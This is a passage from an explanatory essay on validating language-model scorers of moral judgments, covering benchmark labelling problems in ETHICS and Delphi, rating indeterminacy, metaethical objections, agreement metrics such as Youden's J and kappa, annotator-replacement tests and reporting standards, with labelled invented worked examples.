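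Philosophers distinguish between descriptive claims, about how people judge, and normative claims, about what is right. The majority or distribution of people's judgments supports descriptive claims, while a rule or moral theory can support a normative claim if one accepts it. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), surveyed 45 datasets of moral judgments and found that many mix the two. Some are presented as applying a moral theory but take their labels from laypeople. Nine of the 45 name a theory without even minimally explaining it, and eight more name none. For three datasets, Clausen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the data were meant to be descriptive or normative.

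The survey also covers labels written by language models, which Clausen and colleagues think may be acceptable where someone has clearly defined the principles to apply. They see strong limitations where the aim is to describe human judgment. Aijaz and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to score how strongly a case belongs to a moral theory. That task is closer to applying definitions than to polling people, but the definitions have to be precise enough for someone else to check the result.

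### When philosophers relabelled a benchmark

The difference between lay labels and theory labels appears in ETHICS, one of the field's most widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with answers). *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2021) introduced it to cover justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. Its stated aim, for models to predict "widespread moral judgments", sounds descriptive. But several of its sections represent particular moral theories, and Clausen and colleagues report that the sections on justice, utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics came entirely from English-speaking crowdworkers in North America and Great Britain.

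In 2024, two trained philosophers relabelled 100 prompts from each of three categories. Each utilitarian prompt is a pair of scenarios, the first of which is supposed to be more pleasant. The philosophers disagreed with the crowdworkers' label on 19 percent of these pairs. If the 100 pairs were drawn at random, the rate for the whole category could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 28 percent.

If the sample is typical, a scorer that matched the philosophers on every pair would score 81 percent on this part of the benchmark. Any scorer that gets more than 81 percent must match the crowdworkers instead on some of the disputed pairs. A higher score near the top of the scale may therefore only mean that the scorer is better at predicting what the crowdworkers wrote.

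The 19 percent is the rate at which two sources of labels disagree, so the benchmark isn't necessarily wrong about those pairs. To treat the figure as an error rate, someone has to argue that one of the sources is correct. Training in philosophy helps someone see what utilitarianism requires, but it gives them no special knowledge of which of two afternoons people would enjoy more. A large survey might be a better reference for that than two philosophers.

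The philosophers also found faults that are harder to dispute. They judged that 17 percent of the utilitarian prompts and 8 percent of the deontology prompts needed more context before anyone could answer them correctly. Relabelling can't fix these prompts because they lack necessary facts. Someone has to add those facts or let raters answer that they can't tell.

A further 18 percent of the deontology prompts did not test ethical reasoning, because knowing what is physically impossible was enough to answer them. To give an invented example, a scorer could reject the excuse "I can't feed the cat because it has flown to the moon" just because cats can't fly to the moon. The label on such a prompt may be correct, but the scorer gets credit for moral judgment when it has only applied a physical fact.

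In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) found similar material when they examined Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts on short descriptions. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sound health advice but has little to do with ethics. It gave the same answer, that one shouldn't, about drinking coffee as a Mormon, which concerns a religious rule, and drinking coffee while pregnant, which concerns a medical risk. A rater could agree with all three answers, but that would be very little evidence about the quality of the model's moral judgments.

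Faults in one benchmark can also spread to others. Clausen and colleagues trace most of the datasets in their survey back to three sources, including ETHICS. If two scorers do well on two benchmarks that share mislabelled prompts, the second result adds less evidence than it seems to.

### Matching a divided public

The Moral Dilemma Dataset uses the third kind of label, the full distribution. It starts from the 22,451 forum posts mentioned earlier. To reduce the risk that models would favour the narrator or had memorised the threads, GPT-4o-mini retold each post without the forum's framing. It was then asked three times whether the result still looked like forum material. The dataset keeps only the 7.2 percent of posts that GPT-4o-mini never classified as forum material, which leaves 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, or 32 per dilemma on average.

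For each dilemma, the team collected as many verdicts from a model as from people. They then compared the share of people who found the act acceptable with the share of the model's verdicts that called it acceptable. In the tuition case, 40 percent of the raters accept the refusal. A model that always answers "wrong" accepts it 0 percent of the time, so the gap between the two shares is 0.40.

Across all dilemmas, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports an average gap of 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A "council" that pooled the answers of all ten models did best, with a gap of 0.22. The models matched people well when at least 90 percent of the people agreed. When people were split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have changed since.

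The wider gap on contested cases doesn't necessarily mean that the models' verdicts were worse there. A scorer that always gives the majority's answer has a gap of 0.05 where 95 percent of people agree and 0.40 where 60 percent agree. It is perfect when judged against majority labels, but when judged against distributions it does worse the more people disagree. The real models in the paper behaved somewhat like this, often settling on one dominant answer when people were divided. This matters a good deal if someone wants to know which acts are controversial, and much less if they want to know which acts most commenters would condemn.

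The team reduced the gap by giving the model a different set of values to weigh on each run, drawn from values people had cited on similar topics. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on the most contested dilemmas from 0.31 to 0.05. It also fell from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas that the team had not used to build the method.

However, a scorer can achieve a small gap on contested cases without reading them. If it accepted the act on half its runs, it would come within 0.10 of the human share whenever people split 60–40 or closer, but it would be off by at least 0.40 where at least nine in ten agree. Anyone who uses distributions as reference labels therefore needs to test the scorer on clear cases as well as contested ones, as this team did.

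According to the paper, the distribution also comes from people who are comfortable discussing their lives on an English-language forum, and it probably reflects Western, Anglo-American norms. Models told to answer as forum members of a given age and gender came no closer to this human distribution than the best models did without such instructions.

### When one rater would accept two answers

A split vote doesn't show how each rater sees the case. In the tuition example, six raters may be sure the refusal is wrong and four sure it isn't, so any verdict will seem mistaken to at least four of them. Or all ten may think either answer is defensible, and six happened to tick "wrong", in which case none of them will think either verdict is mistaken.

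Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study the second situation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call it *rating indeterminacy* when the instructions allow several valid readings, so that a rater may find more than one answer reasonable. Most rating forms hide this because they use *forced choice*, which allows only one answer. A form can instead ask for a *response set*, which is every answer the rater considers reasonable. With two options, the response set can be "wrong", "not wrong" or both, and a forced-choice form can't record "both".

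An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three causes of variation in human ratings. Raters may interpret the case differently, lose concentration, or find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. How they make that choice can change which scorer looks best.

Suppose raters judge 100 cases. They find only "wrong" reasonable in 50 of them, only "not wrong" in 20, and both answers in the other 30. When forced to choose in those 30, they give people the benefit of the doubt and answer "not wrong". Scorer A marks the same answers as reasonable in every case, but picks "wrong" in those 30. Scorer B picks "not wrong" in those 30, as the raters do, but also in 15 of the 50 cases where the raters find only "wrong" reasonable.

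| Cases | Answers raters find reasonable | Raters' forced choice | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 15 | wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| 20 | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| 30 | either | not wrong | wrong | not wrong |
| **Matches the forced choice** | | | 70 | 85 |
| **Gives an answer raters find reasonable** | | | 100 | 85 |

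Under forced choice, B scores 85 and A scores 70. But A never gives an answer that the raters would reject, while B gives 15, each time scoring a plainly wrong act as acceptable. A also does better if the scorer's job is to flag every act that a reasonable person might condemn, since it flags all 80 such acts and B flags 35.

B is still closer than A for counting only the plainly wrong acts. The correct number is 50, and B gives 35 while A gives 80. Asking A for its response sets would fix its count, because it would then mark the 30 open cases as open. No one can see this unless both the raters and the scorer answer the fuller question.

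Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters using 9 commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. For each way of measuring agreement with people, they picked the scorer that looked best, then checked how well it did on jobs such as filtering out bad content or estimating how common it is. Scorers picked using the standard approach, which is based on forced choices, performed up to 31 percent worse than those picked using response sets.

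The earlier version, with eight models, gives more detail on why. The researchers put each question to each model ten times in both formats, and the models resolved open cases very differently. When a model answered that a summary was not fluent, the chance that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53 across models. On the same task, one forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

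The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the team modeled the human response sets. They varied how often a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and kept that rate the same for all cases within a task. The experiments therefore show how much damage indeterminacy can do across a plausible range, but not how much of it real raters experience. None of the 11 tasks asked for a moral verdict. I expect moral cases to have at least as much indeterminacy as judgments of fluency, but testing this would require collecting response sets.

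This would not take many extra ratings. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings, in which the same item received both a forced choice and a response set, were enough to select scorers almost as well as with complete information. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. In the Moral Decision Dataset, the scoring formula assigns the "morally grey" verdict when the weighted terms nearly cancel out, even though a rater might find such a case clear. For "grey" to work as a "maybe", the instructions would have to tell raters to use it when they find both other answers reasonable, and the scorer would have to follow the same definition.

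### The objection that there is nothing to verify

So far, the difficulty has been choosing among human answers. A more radical objection is that no human answer can make a moral score correct, because there may be no moral facts for the score to match.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a benchmark needs a ground truth, an answer that is correct whatever people think. For ethics, this presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims report facts and are true when they get those facts right. Many philosophers reject it. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and so is neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that moral claims try to state facts but are all false, since there are no objective values. LaCroix and Luccioni object that people who build ethics benchmarks take realism for granted, though they don't claim it is false.

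They apply this to the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The answers describe what people say they want, so using them to conclude how a car ought to behave derives an "ought" from an "is". They add that moral dilemmas have no right answer because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions.

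Talat and colleagues argue against averaging moral judgments. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average guess can be very accurate, and anyone can check it by weighing the ox. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, so Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat the average judgment as an estimate of the right one. They also consider some majority views plainly unethical, such as the widespread hostility towards Roma people in parts of Europe. A model trained on such judgments can at best reproduce the opinions of one population at one time.

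I think these arguments succeed against a claim like "the scorer is 92 percent accurate about right and wrong". But there may still be something to verify, because a score can be wrong in ways that don't depend on moral facts.

One way a score can be wrong is by departing from a stated standard. If a team announces that it will apply the formula from *Moral Compass* with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then a score that uses other weights is wrong, whether or not moral realism is true. Similarly, a chess move can be illegal even though people invented the rules. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that there may be facts about social conventions, which could also serve as a standard, but they argue that researchers who benchmark ethics don't seem to have conventions in mind. Researchers can meet this criticism by claiming less. For example, Clausen and colleagues suggest reporting "agreement" with human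 judgments instead of "accuracy".

The narrower claim can mislead, because a scorer can follow a terrible rule flawlessly, and a reader who sees only the success rate may mistake it for moral competence. A stated standard reduces indeterminacy but rarely removes it, because rules need interpreting. Two careful judges could both accept that people should help family if their own children won't suffer, and still disagree about whether cancelling a holiday counts as suffering.

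A score can also rest on a mistake about the case. If the scorer excuses the refusal because the person "could not afford the fees", it contradicts the description, and a realist and an emotivist can agree that this is an error. The extraction errors described earlier, such as swapping the liar and the victim, are also mistakes about the case. Checking for these mistakes requires a description that settles the facts, and not all do. Talat and colleagues mention that Delphi compared "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" with stabbing someone over a cheeseburger. In the first phrase, the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. Getting the facts right also doesn't settle the verdict, because all ten raters in the tuition case may have understood the facts perfectly and still disagreed.

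The last possibility is that the scorer contradicts a judgment nearly everyone shares. If it approves of torturing a child for fun, almost anyone would call the score wrong without needing a theory of moral truth. Talat and colleagues would reply that whole societies have been confident and mistaken, and they cite the justification of slavery in the 19th century. That is a good reason not to treat consensus as proof. It also matters whose views the consensus includes, and the one that justified slavery excluded enslaved people. Where the sources describe the annotators of the datasets behind Delphi, they were overwhelmingly white and American, so even unanimity among them would show agreement only within that group.

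Near-universal judgments can still help reveal scoring errors. When a scorer contradicts 99 out of 100 varied raters, a scoring mistake is usually a better explanation than a moral discovery, and someone should read the case. But finding no such contradictions is weak evidence of accuracy on a collection like the Moral Decision Dataset, whose posts Aijaz and colleagues chose for their moral ambiguity. Few of these posts are likely to produce near-unanimous verdicts, and the results from the Moral Dilemma Dataset suggest that models do best on clear cases anyway.

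LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that, even if moral facts exist, a benchmark can't cover the rare, high-stakes situations that a system will meet in the world. This is a serious problem for certifying a self-driving car, but a smaller one for a finished collection, where all 13,576 cases are already known and claims about the scores don't have to extend to any others. The problem returns when someone uses those scores to train a system that will face new situations.

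Talat and colleagues would object even to a scorer that passed every test in this section. They argue that any such model should count as "unsafe at any accuracy", because societies work out their ethics through debate, and a machine's verdict gives people nobody to argue with or hold responsible. No choice of reference label can answer this objection, because it concerns what people do with the scores. The objection is strongest when someone uses a score to make a decision about a person, and weaker when a researcher uses scores to count patterns in a collection and publishes the standard behind them so that others can dispute it.

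## Measuring how well machine scores match human ones

Once a team has its reference labels, it needs to measure how well the scorer matches them. The most familiar measure, the percentage of cases on which the two agree, can make a useless scorer look good. For example, suppose a team draws 500 cases at random from a collection, and raters who can't see the machine's scores judge each one. The raters find 50 violations. The scorer flags 40 of these and 45 of the 450 cases in which the raters found no violation.

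| | Raters: violation | Raters: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer marks the case | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Scorer leaves it unmarked | 10 | 405 | 415 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

### Agreement and its alternatives

The scorer and the raters agree on 445 of the 500 cases, or 89 percent. A program that doesn't read the cases and marks no violations would agree with the raters on all 450 non-violations, or 90 percent of the cases, which is a higher rate than the real scorer's.

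The difference appears when we look at violations and non-violations separately. The real scorer has a sensitivity of 40/50 = 0.80 and a specificity of 405/450 = 0.90, so its Youden's J is 0.70. The silent program has sensitivity 0 and specificity 1, so its J is 0. Some researchers prefer *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 for the scorer and 0.50 for the program. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it always ranks scorers in the same order as J.

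Cohen's kappa also exposes the silent program. The scorer marks 17 percent of the cases and the raters call 10 percent violations. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would still agree on 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 76.4 percent of cases. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the scorer actually fills:

kappa = (0.89 − 0.764) ÷ (1 − 0.764) = 0.53

For the silent program, chance agreement is 90 percent and so is actual agreement, which makes kappa 0.

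Someone who opens a marked case will care about the share of marked cases that are violations, which here is 40 out of 85, or 47 percent. The raters found nothing wrong in the other 45, even though the scorer clears 90 percent of non-violations. Violations are so rare that the 10 percent of non-violations it marks outnumber the 80 percent of violations it marks.

### The case for Youden's J

Agreement, kappa and the share of marked cases that are violations all depend on how common violations are. The next table shows results for a scorer with the same sensitivity and specificity on three samples of 500 cases.

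| Violations in the sample | Agreement | Kappa | Marked cases that are violations | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2%) | 90% | 0.21 | 14% | 0.70 |
| 50 (10%) | 89% | 0.53 | 47% | 0.70 |
| 250 (50%) | 85% | 0.70 | 89% | 0.70 |

The kappas alone could suggest that the bottom row describes a much better scorer than the top row. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers should choose scorers by J or balanced accuracy, partly because these figures stay the same across samples. They do so only if the violations in each sample are equally easy to recognise. If one forum's violations are subtler than another's, sensitivity and J will both be lower there.

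Their other argument concerns comparisons between groups. If a share *x* of a group's cases are violations, the scorer will mark this share of the group:

marked share = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x) = 0.10 + 0.70x

Suppose 10 percent of the posts in one forum and 20 percent in another describe violations. The scorer marks 17 percent of the first forum's posts and 24 percent of the second's as violations, so it measures a difference of 7 points when the true difference is 10. J is the ratio of the measured difference to the true one, here 0.7.

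Collot and colleagues give an example with two scorers and 1,000 model responses, 83 of which were violations. Scorer A found 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the other responses. Scorer B found 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. B had higher accuracy and F1, but A had a higher Youden's J (0.61 to 0.49), and the researchers conclude that A is the better scorer.

Which scorer is better depends on the task. A marked 196 responses as violations and B marked 116, so B's raw count is much closer to the true 83, although a team can correct either count. A is better for comparing groups, but by less than its J suggests, because its extra false alarms add noise. Near this violation rate, a team using A would need only about 2 percent fewer cases than a team using B to detect a small difference between two groups.

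J also implies a judgment about which errors are worse. In the 500-case check, each missed violation lowers J by 1/50 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/450, so a miss counts nine times as much. This may suit a team looking for rare abuse, but not one that will publicly accuse people. Reporting sensitivity and specificity next to J lets readers apply their own weights.

The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three scorers. In 75 percent of them, the scorer with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking AI models, compared with 68 percent for accuracy and 62 percent for F1. The simulation drew each scorer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random from the full range of 0 to 1, so many of the scorers were worse than any a team would seriously consider. The gaps between the three metrics could be different among good scorers.

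Balanced accuracy also works with more than two verdicts, such as the "right", "wrong" and "grey" of the Moral Decision Dataset. It is then the scorer's accuracy on each verdict's cases, averaged across the verdicts. A scorer that correctly labels 90 percent of the "right" cases, 80 percent of the "wrong" ones and 10 percent of the "grey" ones gets 0.60, however few grey cases there are.

All these figures come from a sample, so they need confidence intervals. In the invented check, the 95 percent interval for sensitivity is wide, from 0.66 to 0.90, because only 50 cases are violations. The interval for specificity, based on 450 cases, is 0.87 to 0.93. For J it is roughly 0.59 to 0.81, so another scorer with a J of 0.75 on a different sample of this size might be no better.

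### Graded scores

When the scorer gives a number, a team can also measure how far it is from the human score. Suppose human raters score five cases −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and three machine scorers judge the same cases.

| Scorer | Its scores | Mean absolute error | Average signed error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | −1.0, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
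| Timid | −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uneven | −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.95 |

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scorer's numbers follow a straight line when plotted against the raters'. The harsh and timid scorers both have a perfect correlation, so either could rank cases from worst to best. Neither is safe to use with a fixed threshold. If scores below −0.25 count as "wrong", the timid scorer moves the case that raters scored at −0.4 from wrong to grey. The uneven scorer has the smallest mean absolute error, but it doesn't distinguish the worst case from the second worst.

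A scorer that has learned nothing can also have a low mean absolute error. If all the human scores lie between −0.2 and 0.2, a program that always answers 0 will have an error of at most 0.2. The best model in *Moral Compass* also had an error of 0.2, which is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the human scores were spread.

The average signed error can hide even more, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 120 scorer designs, combining ten models with three prompts and four rating scales. People had rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, from 1 to 7. On sentiment, a simple word-list program called TextBlob had an average signed error of only 0.02 points, compared with a typical 0.07 for the language models, even though TextBlob's errors on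 individual sentences were larger.

Across both tasks, the average signed error of a design was only about 0.11 points in either direction, and the researchers consider most of the designs reliable. But the scorers did worse on toxicity, which is closer to moral judgment than sentiment is. The mean absolute error was above half a point for 83 percent of the designs on toxicity, compared with 3 percent on sentiment. The human raters also agreed less about toxicity.

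A scale from −3 to 3 led the scorers to overrate toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, probably because zero on such a scale suggests "neutral" rather than just the midpoint. The Moral Decision Dataset's numeric scores are also centred on zero, so they may have a similar bias.

### The direction and strength of a moral judgment

None of these measures shows why a moral score is off. A scorer may use the same criteria as the raters but give scores that are too mild, or its scores may be strong enough but based on the wrong criteria. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) tries to separate these two errors. The study, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, uses 40 language models and 3,032 comments from a hate-speech dataset that people had already rated.

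Chun places each comment on six axes from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The comments target 50 categories of people. For each category, Chun estimates how strongly each axis predicts the human ratings of severity, which gives a list of six weights, and then does the same for each scorer's ratings. Two formulas compare the lists:

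direction match = ½ × (1 + cosine of the angle between the two lists)

strength error = √[ Σ(scorer's weight − human weight)² ÷ 6 ]

Chun calls the direction match Moral Orientation Fit. It is 1 when the scorer's weights have the same proportions as the raters' and 0 when they are exactly opposed. Chun calls the strength error Vector RMSE, which is 0 when the weights are identical.

Suppose the raters give care a weight of 0.6, purity 0.2 and everything else 0. A scorer that gives care 0.3 and purity 0.1 keeps the same ratio but halves both weights, so its direction match is 1 and its strength error is 0.13. A scorer that gives care 0.2 and purity 0.6 swaps the two weights, so its direction match is 0.8 and its strength error is 0.23.

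The example shows a problem with the second measure. The scorer with reversed priorities has the larger strength error, even though it reacts as strongly overall as the raters do, because the formula measures the whole distance between the lists, including any difference in direction. A scorer can have a low strength error and a badly wrong direction only when the human weights are small, and small weights make the direction hard to estimate.

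Machine and human scores were closest where direction match was high and strength error was low. Chun also compared individual human raters with the machine scorers. When direction match rose by 0.1, strength error fell by about 0.13 among people but only about 0.03 among the scorers. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* concludes that direction match and strength error are tightly coupled in people and more separable in language models. The slopes support this, but direction match accounted for 76 percent of the variation in strength error among the scorers and only 56 percent among people, which suggests the opposite.

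Thirteen of the 40 scorers looked well aligned in their median category. Twelve of these 13 had at least one category with a low strength error but a poor direction, and among the commercial models these failures clustered in politics. However, with 50 categories, most scorers can have at least one failure even if failures are rare. If each category independently had a 5 percent chance of failing, 92 percent of scorers would have at least one failure, which matches the observed 12 out of 13.

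Still, the distinction helps a team choose a fix. A team can rescale scores that are consistently too strong or too weak, but Chun argues that a scorer with the wrong priorities needs new evidence or training for the categories concerned. The team can't tell which problem it has from an overall average, so it should also look at results by category. Chun's data are all English-language comments about social groups, and the pattern may differ for family quarrels or disputes at work.

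### When a scorer may replace a rater

Many teams want to know whether a scorer is good enough to use in place of a person. An agreement of 89 percent can't settle this alone, because it would be poor if raters agreed with one another 99 percent of the time and excellent if they agreed 80 percent of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the scorer with individual raters. Their test needs at least three raters who all label the same random cases, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. It works as follows:

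1. Set one rater aside, say A, and use the others, B and C, as the standard.
2. For each case, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the scorer, and the share who gave the same label as A. The higher share wins the case, and equal shares are a tie.
3. Work out how often the scorer wins or ties, and how often A does.
4. Test whether the scorer's figure is significantly higher than A's figure minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the fact that the machine is cheaper. The authors suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
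5. Repeat this with B and then C set aside, and correct for running several tests.
6. Pass the scorer if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the scorer is closer than A to B and C in 12 of 100 cases, A is closer in 8, and the other 80 are ties. The scorer then wins or ties in 92 percent of cases, and A in 88 percent. With an allowance of 0.1, the scorer only has to do significantly better than 78 percent, and it does (p = 0.001). Without the allowance, it would not significantly beat A, because a lead of four cases could well be luck (p = 0.19).

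The allowance can also let a scorer pass when it does slightly worse than the rater. If A had been closer in 12 cases and the scorer in 8, the scorer would fail with an allowance of 0.1 and pass with 0.2. When Calderon and colleagues tried different allowances on ten datasets, almost all scorers failed below 0.05 and almost all passed above 0.3. They accept any value that researchers can justify. The allowance they suggest is largest when the raters are experts, which makes sense if the aim is to save money but less sense if mistakes have serious consequences.

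Rare violations distort this test much as they distort raw agreement. If 10 of 100 cases are violations and the three raters agree on every case, the program that never marks anything does as well as each rater on 90 cases and worse on 10. With an allowance of 0.2, it counts as beating all three raters and passes. If only 5 of the cases were violations, it would pass even with an allowance of 0.1.

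One label also dominates in a real set of machine-written summaries, where experts gave the top score for consistency 89 percent of the time. The proposed fix is to weight each case by how rare its majority label is. Violations then carry as much total weight as non-violations, as they do in balanced accuracy, and a program that never flags a violation fails.

They also advise testing each question separately. One of their datasets contains replies to young queer people looking for support, which experts rated on ten questions. All six models, which date from 2024, did well at judging whether a reply was sensitive but failed on four other questions. The questions the models struggled with often required emotional or contextual understanding, as many moral cases do.

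### When different raters judged different cases

The Alternative Annotator Test can't be used on most Reddit-based collections because each post has a different set of commenters. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version that requires only that each case have at least three human labels, regardless of who gave them.

For each case, the test draws three of the human labels at random to form a panel. It then makes a copy of the panel in which the machine's label replaces one of the three. Next, it calculates an agreement score for all the human panels together and another for all the mixed panels. The authors mainly use Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement. If the scorer has picked up what the raters agree on, the mixed panels should agree about as well as the human ones, or better. The test tolerates a small drop, which by default is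 a tenth of the human disagreement:

allowed drop = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.40, the mixed panels' alpha is allowed to fall as low as 0.34. To account for chance, the test repeats the procedure several hundred times with freshly drawn cases and labels. The scorer passes if the drop stays within the limit in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

The authors report that about 100 cases are often enough. In simulations with four possible labels, 88 percent of the scorers that were more accurate than the raters passed with 100 cases, and 98 percent passed with 200. Fewer than 5 percent of the less accurate scorers passed at either size, so the main risk of a small sample is that a good scorer will fail. In experiments on real data, the scorers that passed with 300 cases typically needed only about 111 to pass.

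A team that asks only whether an act was "wrong" or "not wrong" should plan to check more cases by hand. With two labels, even a test on 200 cases passed only 82 percent of the better scorers. A sample large enough for this test can still contain too few violations to measure sensitivity, the share of violations that a scorer catches. If the sample has only 10 violations and the scorer catches 8, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.97.

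Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 language models on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35 percent. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95, or 47 percent. The second figure may be slightly too high, because testing a model with several prompts gives it several chances to pass by luck.

One of the datasets, Scruples, consists of moral judgments about real-life anecdotes. The human panels had an alpha of 0.38, so the allowed drop was about 0.06. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.45, while using the much smaller Qwen3-14B lowered it to 0.10. A good result for one scorer on moral cases is therefore weak evidence that another will do well.

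### What passing does not show

Raters and scorers can make the same mistake, for instance when a post leaves out something important. Neither test can detect this.

Whether a scorer passes also depends on the quality of the raters, because it only has to do as well as they do. Omar and colleagues simulated a scorer that answered at random. It never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed in 62 to 92 percent of the runs when human alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to help a scorer pass, and both groups ask researchers to publish the human agreement along with the result.

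A scorer can pass a test that combines all raters' labels and still fail for some groups of raters. In one dataset, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. Four models passed on the combined labels, but only one of them, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. The failures were narrow, and with 13 groups some of them could be due to chance.

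Teams that want to match the full distribution of human judgments need a different test, because a scorer can pass this one by always giving the majority answer, which raises agreement. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version that also fails scorers whose agreement is too high. It needs far more data. Even with 300 cases, only 52 percent of simulated scorers that were exactly as accurate as the raters passed.

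The newer test also replaces only one of the three labels on each case, whereas in a large collection the machine scores nearly every case alone. Passing the test supports treating a machine score like one typical rater's label, but it doesn't show that the score is as good as the majority vote of three people.

### What a validation report should state

Readers can't judge these figures without knowing how the team obtained them, and many teams have none to report. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation, which found that fewer than 8 percent of the studies that used a language model as a scorer explicitly checked it against human judgment.

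*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, September 2026) presents a reporting form for teams that use an LLM as judge (LLJ). Its 45 questions are split across five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the scorer. Among other things, the team reports where the cases came from, whose values the criteria contain, and which models and prompts it tried before settling on one. The team also reports the final model's version, settings and date of access, the full prompt, and the rule that turns the model's output into a score.

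The researchers recommend testing a scorer on a mixture of random and difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but a team should report the two parts separately, because the difficult cases would distort the overall error rate. The 45 questions don't ask whether raters saw the machine's scores, which can matter a great deal, and they don't specifically ask for intervals. With both added, a report on the invented check might contain the following:

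| What to state | Entry for the invented check |
|---|---|
| Case selection | 500 cases drawn at random from the whole collection, none excluded |
| Raters | Three trained raters per case, with their backgrounds, instructions and agreement; the majority label is the reference |
| Blinding | Raters saw only the case and recorded their labels before seeing any machine output |
| Results | Sensitivity 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.90), specificity 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93), J 0.70 (0.59 to 0.81), and the same figures by category |
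| Counts | 40 violations marked, 10 missed, 45 false alarms, 405 non-violations left unmarked |
| Scorer | Exact model version, access date, settings, full prompt and rating scale |
| Earlier attempts | Every other model and prompt tried, and the separate cases used to choose among them |

The four counts fit on one line, and readers can use them to calculate any measure they prefer. If the team also ran a replacement test, it should state the allowance and why it chose it, since the allowance can determine the result.

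Changing a scorer's model or prompt can change the kind of errors it makes, even when the number of errors stays about the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models judge whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct. The models were right 96.5 percent of the time on average, but a more detailed prompt reduced the share of errors that were too lenient by 29 percentage points, and switching models changed it by as much as 56 points. In a moral scorer, a shift of that size could change the errors from mostly excusing wrong acts to mostly condemning innocent ones.

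Chehbouni and colleagues also point out that companies may update or withdraw their models without notice. If the model version or the prompt changes, the team needs to check a new sample before applying the old agreement figures to the new scores.

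## Checking the reasons behind a score

Sensitivity, kappa and the replacement tests all compare verdicts, so a scorer gets full credit for a correct verdict even if its reason is poor. Suppose a scorer marks an act as wrong whenever someone lies. Most lies in the posts are selfish, so its verdicts usually match the raters'. But it will mark an act as wrong even when a woman lies to a violent ex-husband about where she lives.

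If such cases are rare, a small random sample can easily miss them. Someone who also read the scorer's reasons could notice the problem even in cases it scored correctly, because "she lied" would keep appearing as the whole explanation. Checking the reasons matters even more when a team uses the scorer on new kinds of post, which a sample from the old collection can't represent.

Researchers check reasons much less often than verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, but only 39 percent assessed the quality of the reasoning.

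### Same verdict, different reasons

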